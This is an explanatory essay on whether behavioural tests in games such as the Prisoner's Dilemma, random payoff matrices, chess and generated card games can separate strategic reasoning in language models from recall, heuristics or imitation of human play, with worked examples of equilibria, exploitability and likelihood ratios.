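# Can behavioural tests separate strategic reasoning from next-token prediction in language models?

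## Next-token prediction, games and strategic choice

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Companies increasingly let these programs negotiate and buy for them, and researchers use games to test how well they choose when the outcome also depends on others. Strategic reasoning means working out what others will probably do and choosing the action that does best against that. A behavioural test assesses this reasoning using only the model's output, not its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its internal activity.

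In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had several models each play a single-round version of this game 100 times. DeepSeek-R1, which its developer had trained to write out reasoning before answering, defected all 100 times.

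A language model that defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma may have compared the payoffs and found that defecting always gives the higher one. It may also have recognised the game and reproduced the textbook answer. Both explanations predict that the model will defect every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry traces the game to a 1950 experiment by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, and people have been writing about it ever since. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the solution of a named game like this one appears thousands of times in a training corpus.

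The results for the other models that Li and Shirado tested leave it unclear whether defection is a sign of calculation. DeepSeek-V3, which has no trained-in reasoning step, cooperated in only 3 trials out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated in 95 and its reasoning model o1 in 16. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in all 100, and in 96 with its extended thinking switched on. If defection did indicate calculation, DeepSeek-V3 would be calculating nearly as much as DeepSeek-R1, and Claude hardly at all. Newer models have replaced all of these, but a defection by one of them would be ambiguous in the same way.

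A model's recall of a familiar game sometimes shows in its behaviour. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026), the experimenters described a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to GPT-4o without naming it. GPT-4o still identified the game in its written reasoning, and it never defected in the opening round. When the experimenters flipped the payoffs, it defected in the opening round in 70% of runs if it answered directly, but in only 35% if it reasoned first. They suspect that reasoning first made the model rely more on its presumptions about the game.

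### How models produce text, and how developers train them

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature rescales the probabilities. Values below one concentrate them on the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always takes the most likely one. A model told to answer with only a letter therefore makes its move in a single token. A model told to reason first generates a chain of thought, often many hundreds of tokens long, which becomes part of the text it uses to predict the final letter.

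"Next-token prediction" refers both to this way of producing text and to the objective of pretraining, the first stage of training, and conflating the two causes a good deal of confusion. In pretraining, developers feed the model a large corpus of web pages, books and code. At each position the model gives its probabilities for the next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. (Formally, it minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token.) This objective rewards the model for predicting what people wrote about games, including wrong answers, but not for winning them. A model can get better at this by memorising solutions or by acquiring some procedure that also works on payoffs it has never seen, which it would need for exercises with new numbers. We cannot tell from the objective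 alone which of these a model has done.

Developers then train the model further. In training by human feedback, people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Reinforcement learning on checked answers uses a program instead of human raters. The model attempts a problem many times, the program checks each attempt, for instance by running the code or verifying the proof, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The reward depends on whether the answer was right, and the rewarded text need not resemble anything in the corpus.

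"Trained only to predict a corpus" was a fair description of early language models, but it is no longer true of current ones. It fails for games in particular because developers can train models on them directly. *GIFT* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a set of classic matrix games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, to bring the model's choices into line with equilibrium play. A model trained this way might defect because training reinforced that choice, without calculating anything or drawing on textbook accounts of the game.

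Researchers dispute how much the later training changes. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati offers the working hypothesis that reasoning models still perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He says training on checkable answers gives a model enough examples of what the steps look like to piece together a plausible result. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, which sells such models, replies that they reason as a human would, and that one well-known set of negative results came from a training quirk in models now obsolete. Neither argues from the fact that the models emit one token at a time, and rightly so, because every language model does that regardless of how it computes the probabilities.

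The title question is therefore about the computation that gives a token such as "defect" a high probability. The model could be reproducing the solution of a game from its training text (recall), or applying a simple rule that often gives a good action without any model of the opponent (a heuristic). Or it could be predicting what the opponent will do and working out the best response.

### Best responses and dominant actions

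In economics, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A game with two players and a few actions fits into a table called a payoff matrix. The one below comes from *Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

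| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Defect** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

Akata and colleagues described such a table to a language model in sentences of the form "if you choose this and the other player chooses that, you win so many points", and replaced the names of the actions with neutral letters.

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given a belief about what the other player does. Suppose the row player believes that the other will cooperate with probability c. Cooperating then earns 8c on average, and defecting earns 10c + 5(1 − c), or 5 + 5c. Defecting therefore earns 5 − 3c more, which is positive for every c between 0 and 1, so it is the best response to any belief. In the terminology of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defecting strictly dominates cooperating.

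Strategic reasoning involves a belief about the opponent, but in a game with a dominant action that belief makes no difference to the choice. Even a model that calculated its way to defection would have shown only that it can compare numbers within a column. Its written explanation may not help much either. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, reproduces a reply in which GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, defends its defection by calling it the dominant strategy. A model could give that answer after doing the calculation or by repeating what textbooks say.

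Not every model compares numbers reliably, though. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) pairs the Prisoner's Dilemma with the harmony game, where cooperating is the dominant action and private and joint interests don't conflict. Models without a reasoning step cooperated in the harmony game only about 60% of the time, although any player who compared the payoffs would always have cooperated.

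### Nash equilibrium, mixed strategies and exploitability

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is mutual defection. When an opponent departs from equilibrium, a player may get a higher payoff by departing from it too. Many games have no equilibrium in which each player sticks to a single action. The game below is an example. It is zero-sum, so the column player (Column) loses whatever the row player (Row) wins, and the cells show Row's winnings.

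| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3 | −1 |
| **Row 2** | −2 | 1 |

In the top left cell, Column pays 3 and would rather move to column 2, where Row pays 1. Row then prefers row 2, where Row wins 1. Column responds by moving to column 1 and wins 2, and Row goes back to row 1, which returns the players to the top left cell. A player loses whenever the other can foresee their action.

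The solution is a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over actions. Let Row play row 1 with probability p. If Column plays column 1, Row wins 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 on average. If Column plays column 2, Row wins −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p. Column will choose whichever is smaller, so Row does best by making the two equal, which gives p = 3/7. Let Column play column 1 with probability q. Row 1 then yields 4q − 1 on average and row 2 yields 1 − 3q, and these are equal at q = 2/7. With these probabilities, Row wins 1/7 per round on average, which is the value of the game, and neither player can do better by changing only their own probability.

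Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from this point. It is the total that the players could gain by switching to best responses, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose both players choose by tossing a fair coin. Row then wins (3 − 1 − 2 + 1)/4 = 1/4 on average. If Row always played row 1 while Column kept tossing a coin, Row would win 1 on average, a gain of 3/4. If Column always played column 2 while Row kept tossing a coin, Column would lose nothing on average instead of 1/4, a gain of 1/4. The exploitability is therefore 3/4 + 1/4 = 1.

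That number depends on the size of the payoffs, so Nie and colleagues divide it by twice the payoff range, which here is 3 − (−2) = 5. The result is 0.10. They ask a model for both players' probabilities and count the answer as a success if the normalised figure is below 0.10. Coin-tossing therefore just fails in this game, but it succeeded on 18% of their random 2×2 matrices. A cautious rule, under which each player takes the action whose worst outcome is least bad, succeeded on 72% of them, although it fails in the game above, where it picks row 1 and column 2 and has a normalised exploitability of 0.20. A model's success rate means little without the success rates of such rules on the same games.

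Exploitability can also serve as a training reward, because a program can compute it from the matrix alone. Nie and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on freshly generated 2×2 and 3×3 games, rewarding low exploitability and never showing it a solution. On 5×5 games, which were not in this training, its success rate rose from 2% to an average of 37% across three training runs, counting the best of four answers to each game. The individual runs reached 58%, 40% and 14%, so the method is erratic. Still, the gain can't have come from copying solutions to the 5×5 matrices.

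Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found that language models are not good at mixed strategies, even though they draw their tokens at random. He asked six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always gave the more likely letter, and GPT-6 Luna gave the less likely one in only 6 of 960 replies. With a random-number tool, all six models came close to the stated probabilities. Foster also read replies from a game with a mixed equilibrium. In every reply he read from three of the models (for one of them, in the column role only), the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. Someone who saw only the moves would have concluded that these models could not find the equilibrium.

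A choice in a behavioural test is evidence of strategic reasoning only to the extent that recall and the likely heuristics would have produced a different choice. DeepSeek-R1's hundred defections do not meet that condition. Two quite different computations may also produce the same outputs on every game that anyone has tried, so the outputs may not be enough to identify which one a model uses. When cooperation changes sharply between models, the cause may be a different disposition, with no change in capability, meaning what a model can do with the right prompts, tools and thinking time. Affonso found that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Yet scores on coordination games varied little across all 25 models that he tested.

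## Stating rival explanations that predict different choices

Strategic reasoning is a kind of computation, while next-token prediction describes how a model produces text, so a model that predicts tokens may or may not reason strategically. Similarly, a chess player who calls out moves one at a time may or may not have calculated them.

A language model that plays every game perfectly and one that plays at random are both next-token predictors, so the label can't be used to predict a model's choices. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, make a similar point with two imagined models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why only one of them answers questions about pitchers well. They also argue that a thing's function changes when its makers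 rework it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its manufacturer developed it as one. Developers have likewise reworked language models to answer questions. A sceptic could accept both arguments and still doubt that a model works out what its opponent will do.

The same confusion can favour the models. In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) conclude from their experiments that strategic reasoning can emerge from language modelling objectives alone. But the models they tested included OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which had further training in reasoning, and the paper reports a clear gap between how well reasoning and non-reasoning models best-respond, so we can't tell from their results what pretraining does by itself.

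"Strategic reasoning" is also a loose term. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, finds that researchers studying human play and those studying machine play asked closely related questions but measured strategic reasoning in fundamentally different ways. A test therefore needs narrower hypotheses about both strategic reasoning and next-token prediction.

### The stochastic-parrot argument and the reply to it

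Bender, Gebru and colleagues made the best-known sceptical argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which dates from the time of GPT-3. They held that a language model has no communicative intent, no model of the world and no model of its reader's state of mind, because it is trained only on the form of language and never by sharing thoughts with a listener. They described such a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" and called it a stochastic parrot. If they were right, a language model could not hold a belief about an opponent, and any good play would have to come from something other than such beliefs.

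Bender and colleagues also argued from experiments in which researchers had removed accidental cues from tests of language understanding. They took the results to show that models such as BERT, an early language model from Google, had been relying on those cues. This argument applies to games better than the one about form, because researchers can use it to work out what to change in a test and what should happen if the sceptic is right.

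The usual reply is that predicting text well may require a model of whatever produced it. In a transcript of two people haggling over a used car, for example, the buyer's next offer depends on how much the buyer can spend and what the buyer thinks the seller will accept. A system that represents these things will predict the offer better than one that represents only which words tend to follow which. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) claims that language models sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the people in a text, and that these representations then influence the prediction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) extends the argument to the world those people live in, since it affects what they write, but concedes that modelling more of the world brings diminishing returns in accuracy.

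*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that if some procedure can tell a model's text from real text by looking at k tokens, the model's next-token loss can still be lowered. It follows that if a model's loss could not be lowered any further, no such procedure could tell its game transcripts from real ones. Its moves would then depend on the payoffs and on the opponent's earlier moves much as real players' moves do.

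The reply answers the claim that a model trained on text could not represent an opponent, but it does not show that a particular model does so in a particular game. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting people's mistakes as well as their good moves, so imitation of people should be treated as a separate rival explanation.

### Predictions from the training objective

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived testable predictions from the sceptical intuition. They reasoned that a system shaped by next-word prediction should do better on common tasks than on equally difficult rare ones, and better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text. They expected this even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant, such as decoding a cipher.

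Their argument for the second prediction uses Bayes' rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one that maximises P(input | output) × P(output). In a cipher, only one message fits the input, so P(output), which is how common the message is as text, should make no difference. But if the model estimates the fit imperfectly, several messages may seem possible, and it may output a more common message instead of the correct one.

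GPT-4 behaved as predicted. McCoy and colleagues gave it a sentence in a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, the most common shift online, and it decoded the sentence correctly. When they shifted the same sentence by 12 places, it gave a fluent but wrong answer, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". With the 13-place shift, it decoded 51% of high-probability sentences and 13% of low-probability ones.

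GPT-4 decoded 13% of the low-probability sentences, so it must have some procedure for decoding and not only recall, although the procedure is unreliable and biased towards familiar text. The experimenters made these sentences by swapping in unlikely words and shuffling the result, so hardly any of them can have been in the corpus. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder for language models than others, and they explicitly don't claim that the models can't do them.

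The first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, showed the same pattern. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1 was much better at rare tasks than earlier models, but its decoding accuracy still ranged from 47% on the least probable sentences to 92% on the most probable. On some pairs of tasks, o1 scored about the same on the common and rare versions, and a difference appeared only when the experimenters made both harder. On other pairs, the difference was in the length of the reasoning. For example, o1 scored 100% when forming acronyms from first letters and 99.9% when forming them from second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters.

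Models have improved a lot since then, so these percentages are out of date, but the method still applies to games. Equal scores on a famous game and an altered one may only mean that both were too easy. A model that tends to choose the textbook action may still be calculating, with familiarity biasing its errors towards that action.

In Quanta Magazine's essay of July 2026, researchers on both sides accept that reasoning models get impressive results but disagree about where the results come from. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whose study found models using surface-level shortcuts on visual puzzles, wants models to reach "the right answer for the right reason", so that people can trust them when nobody can check their answers. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google asks only that a system apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not we call that reasoning. Linzen's criterion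 is easier to test than Mitchell's.

Kambhampati's hypothesis of approximate retrieval is harder to test. On his account, models succeed only up to a limit, which newer models have extended. Unless someone states in advance which games lie beyond that limit, any success can count as retrieval from a slightly larger stock of examples. The reasoning hypothesis has the same weakness if its defenders can attribute every failure to an arithmetic error. To make either hypothesis testable, its defenders have to specify which choices it predicts in which games.

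### Four explanations that a test can separate

We can replace the two sides of this dispute with four explanations of a model's choice in a game. We can see how they differ in the money request game, which Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli gave to eight models. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels. Suppose we tell a model that its opponent always asks for 17.

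- If the model relies on recall, it gives the answer that it has read for this game, whatever we said about the opponent.
- If it uses a heuristic, it follows a simple rule, such as asking for the maximum or undercutting by one.
- If it imitates, it asks for what people in the corpus tend to ask for in such a situation, including their mistakes.
- If it computes a best response, it compares the payoffs given its belief about the opponent. Asking for 16 earns 36 and asking for 20 earns 20, so it asks for 16.

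A request for 16 would be evidence against a rule of asking for the maximum, but a rule of undercutting by one also leads to 16. If the bonus is cut from 20 to 2, asking for 16 earns 18, less than the 20 the model would get by asking for 20. A model that computes a best response will then switch to 20, while one that undercuts by habit will stay at 16.

When Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli let the models choose freely in the original game, the choices concentrated on 11, 19 and 20. Asking for 19 is the best response to an opponent who asks for 20. Asking for 11 is much harder to justify, because it earns less than asking for 20 against every opponent except one who asks for 12. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli attribute such choices to heuristics that favour the ends of a range. But when they specified how deeply the opponent reasoned, most of the models could find the best response, even when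 that opponent reasoned fairly deeply. The same model may therefore use a heuristic in one condition and work out the best response in another, so conclusions about whether a model reasons strategically should specify the conditions tested.

The table lists each explanation's general predictions. "Right" means the best response to the opponent described. Each alteration, whether to the payoffs or to the opponent, changes which action is right.

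| Explanation | Named game | Disguised game, same payoffs | Changed payoffs | Changed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recall** | Right, if the published answer is | No better than guessing, unless the model recognises the game | The old answer, now wrong | The old answer, now wrong |
| **Heuristic** | Right where the rule happens to fit | Same as in the named game | Right only where the rule still fits | No change, unless the rule mentions the opponent |
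| **Imitation** | What people usually choose | What people choose in situations like the new story | Shifts as people's choices would | Shifts as people's choices would |
| **Computing a best response** | Right | Right | The new right action | The new right action |

Testing a model on a named game barely distinguishes between the rival explanations. Disguising the game tests only for recall, and can fail even at that, since GPT-4o recognised an unnamed Prisoner's Dilemma. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) varied the presentation of two-player zero-sum games with perfect information. The models fell short of optimal play by about the same amount however the game was represented. This is some evidence against recall, because models that relied on a familiar presentation should have done worse with an unfamiliar one. But a poor heuristic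 and a faulty calculation would both produce the same steady shortfall.

Imitation of human play is the hardest explanation to separate from computation, because people also respond to payoffs and opponents. The useful games are those where people reliably depart from the best response or follow a known pattern. In games where players contribute to a common pot, for example, people tend to contribute less over successive rounds. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) predicts that models' contributions will not decline in this way, because the category of the game determines their play and they don't revise their beliefs about the other players. Steady contributions would be evidence against both imitation of human play and continual updating of the best response.

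More direct evidence comes from Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides a fixed stock of resources among several contests. *Not Yet* (2026) compared strategies from people and language models in one tournament. The models' allocations clustered around salient numbers and did worse than people's, which the study attributes to templates poorly adapted to the opponents. This looks more like a heuristic than imitation, but it doesn't rule out imitation, since a corpus holds more writing about such games than records of people playing them.

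The rival explanations in some studies are less sharply opposed than this. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ask whether models are memorisers, or stochastic parrots, or whether they have distinctive playing styles. They had models play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in which each round had a fixed chance of being the last. In a sample of moves, Google's Gemini models cooperated 87% of the time when that chance was 10%, 71% when it was 25%, and only once in 148 moves when it was 75%. OpenAI's models cooperated 90% of the time at 10%, 80% at 25%, and in all ten sampled moves at 75%.

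Payne and Alloui-Cros take the models' different styles, and their attention to the length of the game, as strong evidence against memorisation. But two companies could have trained different dispositions into their models without either model calculating anything. A model could also have learned from textbooks that cooperation is worthwhile when a game is likely to go on, and played as Gemini did by following that rule of thumb.

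Changing one payoff would help distinguish a model that follows the rule of thumb from one that calculates its expected payoff. In their game, mutual cooperation paid 3 each, mutual defection paid 1 each, and a lone defector got 5. Suppose the game has a 25% chance of ending after each round, and the opponent cooperates until the model first defects, then defects for good. If we ignore the cap on the number of rounds, the game lasts four rounds on average, so always cooperating earns 4 × 3 = 12 and always defecting earns 5 + 3 × 1 = 8. If mutual defection paid 2.8 instead, always defecting would earn 5 + 3 × 2.8 = 13.4 and become the best response. A model following the rule of thumb would still cooperate, because the game is as likely to continue as before.

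### How strongly a result favours one explanation

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a result under one explanation divided by its probability under another. Multiplying the prior odds of the two explanations by this ratio gives the updated odds. The probabilities below are illustrative. In a real test, they would come from running the heuristic on the same games and from records of how people played them.

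In a famous game, a model might choose the right action with probability 0.95 whether it recalls the answer or computes it. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.95 = 1, so a right answer doesn't change the odds between the two explanations. Repeating the game a hundred times doesn't help, because each repetition multiplies the odds by 1.

Suppose the model plays ten altered games with two actions each and gets nine right. If an explanation implies a probability p of being right in each game, the probability of this result is 10 × p⁹ × (1 − p). For computation, p might be 0.9, to allow for slips. For recall, p is 0.5, because the remembered answer is now right only by chance. For the heuristic, p is 0.72, the share of random 2×2 games on which the cautious rule in Nie and colleagues' study succeeded. For imitation, p is 0.8 if we assume that people get 80% of such games right.

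| Explanation | Chance of being right per game | Probability of nine right in ten | Ratio in favour of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing a best response** | 0.90 | 0.387 | – |
| **Imitation** | 0.80 | 0.268 | 1.4 |
| **Heuristic** | 0.72 | 0.146 | 2.7 |
| **Recall** | 0.50 | 0.010 | 40 |

The same nine right answers are strong evidence against recall, weak evidence against the heuristic and almost none against imitation. Someone who began with even odds between computation and the heuristic should still give the heuristic a probability above one in four. A score of 90% on novel games would therefore justify ruling out recall, but not the broader claim that the model "isn't just pattern matching".

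A result counts against an explanation only if that explanation made the result unlikely. More games of the same kind help, but slowly. With 36 right out of 40, the ratio against the heuristic is about 50 to 1. Games in which the heuristic gives the wrong action provide much stronger evidence per game. If a model that follows the heuristic departs from it one time in ten, three right answers in three such games give a ratio of 0.9³/0.1³, or 729 to 1. This ratio applies only to that heuristic, and a different one might get all three games right. A stored table of answers could match any finite list of choices, so the ratios never rule out every conceivable rival.

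These calculations treat the games as independent. Ten relabelled copies of one payoff matrix are closer to a single game, because a model that gets one right will probably get the others right for the same reason. In the extreme case, the model gets either all ten right or all ten wrong, and ten right answers then favour computation over recall by only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1.

Failures are evidence too. If the model had got five of the ten altered games right, the ratio would have been about 165 to 1 in favour of recall over computation with a 0.9 chance of solving each game. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that a model that computes its answers rarely makes mistakes. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli found that arithmetic errors explained much of the models' poorer performance in one number-guessing game, and that accepting answers within 10% of the target, rather than 5%, often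 raised the scores meaningfully. A model can form a belief, try to best-respond to it and get the multiplication wrong. An experimenter can estimate how often this happens by giving the model the same calculations outside the game.

The experimenter should write down the rival rules and their probabilities before the model plays, because anyone who has seen ten answers can devise a rule that fits nine of them.

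## Choosing games whose solutions cannot be remembered

Contamination means that a test's questions or answers were in the model's training text. According to *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), some models scored up to 8% higher on GSM8k (a popular set of school mathematics problems) than on a new set modelled on it. Games are especially prone to contamination because textbooks reuse the same few examples and the solution is often a single word. Developers rarely publish their training text, so a tester usually can't search it for a particular game. It is safer to use a game whose solution can't be in that text. The table compares four kinds of game on this point.

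| Kind of game | What the model may have read | What the tester has to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Named game** | The game and its solution | Very little |
| **Disguised game, same payoffs** | The game and its solution, which help only if the model recognises it | Write the disguise and look for signs of recognition |
| **Procedurally generated matrix** | Methods for solving such matrices, but very probably not this solution | Compute the solution and run simple rules on the same games |
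| **Generated multi-stage game** | Similar games and general advice on playing them | Check that the written rules match the program; many games are too large to solve |

Named games are still useful as a baseline. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) runs each game in its standard form and in altered forms, so that worse performance on the altered forms can count as a sign of recall. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) proposes disguising games with a bare matrix, arbitrary labels and several kinds of story, but hasn't tried these disguises on models. A model may still recognise a disguised game, as GPT-4o did.

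*CHBench* (2025), which tests models on four classic games and 11 random ones, argues that the classic games cannot have leaked in pretraining because each is a class of games and not a specific instance. This is partly right for games with a mixed equilibrium, where new payoffs give new probabilities. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, defection is dominant for any payoffs in the right order, so a model trained on the solution to one instance can reuse it for all the others. The instance is not always new either. One game in *CHBench* has payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 5 for a lone defector, as in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament.

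Random payoffs don't fully solve this problem if the games are small. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses 2,416 procedurally generated 2×2 games, but these have only 12 distinct structures, all well studied and abundant in training data. A model could match a new payoff matrix to one of the 12 and recall how people play that type of game.

### Random payoff matrices

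Nie and colleagues filled each cell of a zero-sum matrix with a random whole number from −9 to 9 and then rescaled the payoffs. With 19 possible values per cell, there are 130,321 such 2×2 matrices and about 10³² of size 5×5. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B only the numbers and sampled four answers for each of 50 games per size. They counted a game as solved if the best of the four answers met their 0.10 threshold for normalised exploitability.

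| Share of games solved | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 34% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| **Original model shown three solved examples** | 10% | 2% | 0% | – |
| **Equal probabilities for all actions** | 18% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| **Maximin rule** | 72% | 74% | 28% | 10% |
| **Model trained on solved games** | 100% | 97% | 61% | 32% |
| **The same, first answer only** | 100% | 84% | 33% | 12% |

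The original model's scores are low, but they still overstate its ability because it had four attempts at each game. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 34% with four attempts would correspond to about 10% with one. On 5×5 games, none of its first answers succeeded.

Nie and colleagues conclude that competence on named games comes from recall, not computation. The low scores show that this model could not solve new matrices in this format. But the familiar benchmarks require a single action in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas this test requires two probability distributions. The test therefore removed the game's name and made the task harder at the same time. A cleaner comparison would use the same kind of game and the same form of answer, and vary only whether the game is named.

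The solved examples made the model perform worse. Nie and colleagues attribute this to template-matching, meaning the model may have imitated the examples instead of working out a method from them. One could check this by counting how often its answers repeat probabilities from the examples.

Maximin, the cautious rule from the first section, doesn't involve predicting what the opponent will do. It did so well on small games because many small zero-sum games have an equilibrium in which each player sticks to a single action, and maximin finds such an equilibrium whenever one exists.

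Ignoring ties, a 2×2 game has no equilibrium in single actions exactly when its two largest payoffs are diagonally opposite. The second largest is equally likely to be in any of the other three cells, and only one of those is diagonally opposite the largest. So one game in three needs a mixed strategy, and maximin solves the other two exactly. For n×n games, the share with an equilibrium in single actions is (n!)²/(2n − 1)!, which is about 4% for 5×5. Most of maximin's 28% on 5×5 games must therefore come from answers that are wrong but within the 0.10 tolerance.

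A tester can run each known heuristic on every game the program draws and discard the games that any of them solves. For 2×2 games, that means keeping only those with the two largest payoffs on a diagonal, and checking that neither maximin nor equal probabilities come within the tolerance. Larger games need the same kind of check. When Nie and colleagues drew 20×20 payoffs from a bell curve instead of using whole numbers, equal probabilities solved every game, because they are close to optimal in large matrices of that kind.

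### What training on fresh games added

Nie and colleagues then trained the model on freshly generated 2×2 and 3×3 games, each paired with the equilibrium a solver had computed. Its success on 5×5 games rose to 61%, compared with an average of 37% from training on exploitability alone. Again, recall can't explain the improvement. A second small model, Llama-3-8B, also reached 61% after the same kind of training.

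It is less clear whether the trained model did more than apply a heuristic. Maximin gives one answer per game, so the fair comparison is with the model's first answers. These beat maximin by 28 percentage points on 2×2 games, but by only 5 points on 5×5 games and 2 points on 7×7 games. With 50 games, the standard error of a success rate can be as high as 7 points, which is larger than the gaps on 5×5 and 7×7 games. The model trained on exploitability got 21% of 5×5 games right on its first answer, worse than maximin.

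Shuffling a game's rows and columns should only reorder the actions in the strategy that any correct solving method gives. Shuffling changed the trained model's average reward by 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nie and colleagues call this near zero, but the reward is one minus the normalised exploitability, so a change of 0.05 is half the exploitability allowed for a success.

The model's success rate fell to about 1% on 12×12 games. To find out whether it failed because the matrices were big or because the games were hard to solve, the researchers made big matrices that contained easy games. The small example below does the same by adding a row and a column to the game from the first section.

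| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3 | −1 | 6 |
| **Row 2** | −2 | 1 | 6 |
| **Row 3** | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Row 3 gives Row a lower payoff than row 1 in every column, so Row never plays it. Once Column knows this, Column never plays column 3, because it always loses 6 there, more than in either other column. This leaves the original game, so in equilibrium Row still plays row 1 with probability 3/7 and Column still plays column 1 with probability 2/7. Nie and colleagues call this dominated padding. They used it to expand 3×3 games to 12×12, and as a control they put the same 3×3 blocks in the top-left corner of otherwise random matrices.

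The model trained on solved games succeeded on 95% of the games with dominated padding, averaged over three training runs, and on 6% of those with random padding in the only run tested. The original model solved none of either kind. Matrix size therefore can't explain the collapse by itself. Prompt length can't either, because success on 3×3 games stayed at 83% when irrelevant text made the prompt as long as one for a 12×12 game.

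Nie and colleagues also infer that the trained model recognised dominated actions, since a model that merely spotted the 3×3 block should have succeeded with random padding too. This doesn't follow, because random padding changes the equilibrium, so the solution to the block is no longer the solution to the game. Suppose a model always solved the top-left block and gave every other action a probability of zero. If the block was in that corner in both conditions, this model would succeed with dominated padding and fail with random padding, as the trained model did. Shuffling the rows and columns of the padded games would distinguish the two explanations.

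The study mostly concerns one small model, and Nie and colleagues say that their results don't establish a general law of strategic reasoning. The answer format was also strict. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave a readable answer only 8% of the time, so we can't infer much about its reasoning from its near-zero score. Models that can reason at length may do far better. In Foster's experiment, several models worked out the equilibrium probabilities of a small game before choosing.

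### Chess, where memory and calculation mix

Whether a model can remember a solution depends more on how the test selects its problems than on how large the game is. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *ChessArena* that chess virtually eliminates concerns about contamination because it has an estimated 10⁴⁷ possible positions, far more than the number of 5×5 matrices above. But a random matrix is almost certainly new, while every chess game starts from the same position and usually passes through openings that people have recorded thousands of times. The puzzles in *ChessArena* come from a public database, so their solutions may also be in the training text.

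A model can therefore recall its first moves and calculate later ones, and we can't tell from the result of the game where it switched. None of the 2025 language models tested in *ChessArena* beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like an average amateur. In one condition, the prompt gave only the moves so far, so the model had to reconstruct the board. Without a list of legal moves, GPT-4.1 and some others mostly continued from the last move, which Liu and colleagues compare to guessing.

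Liu and colleagues also trained a small model on chess. It chose one of the three best moves in 40% of positions when the prompt listed the legal moves, and in 20% without the list. They accept that the model may still depend on memorisation.

### Generated card games

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) generates two-player zero-sum card games with betting, which have the sequential moves and hidden information that a payoff matrix lacks. The program randomly chooses the deck, the hand sizes, the scoring, the order of the phases (betting, auctions, simultaneous moves, chances to peek at cards) and the conditions that trigger each phase. It then assembles a rulebook from the text attached to each component. The whole game can be reproduced from its seed, a single number, and the stored settings.

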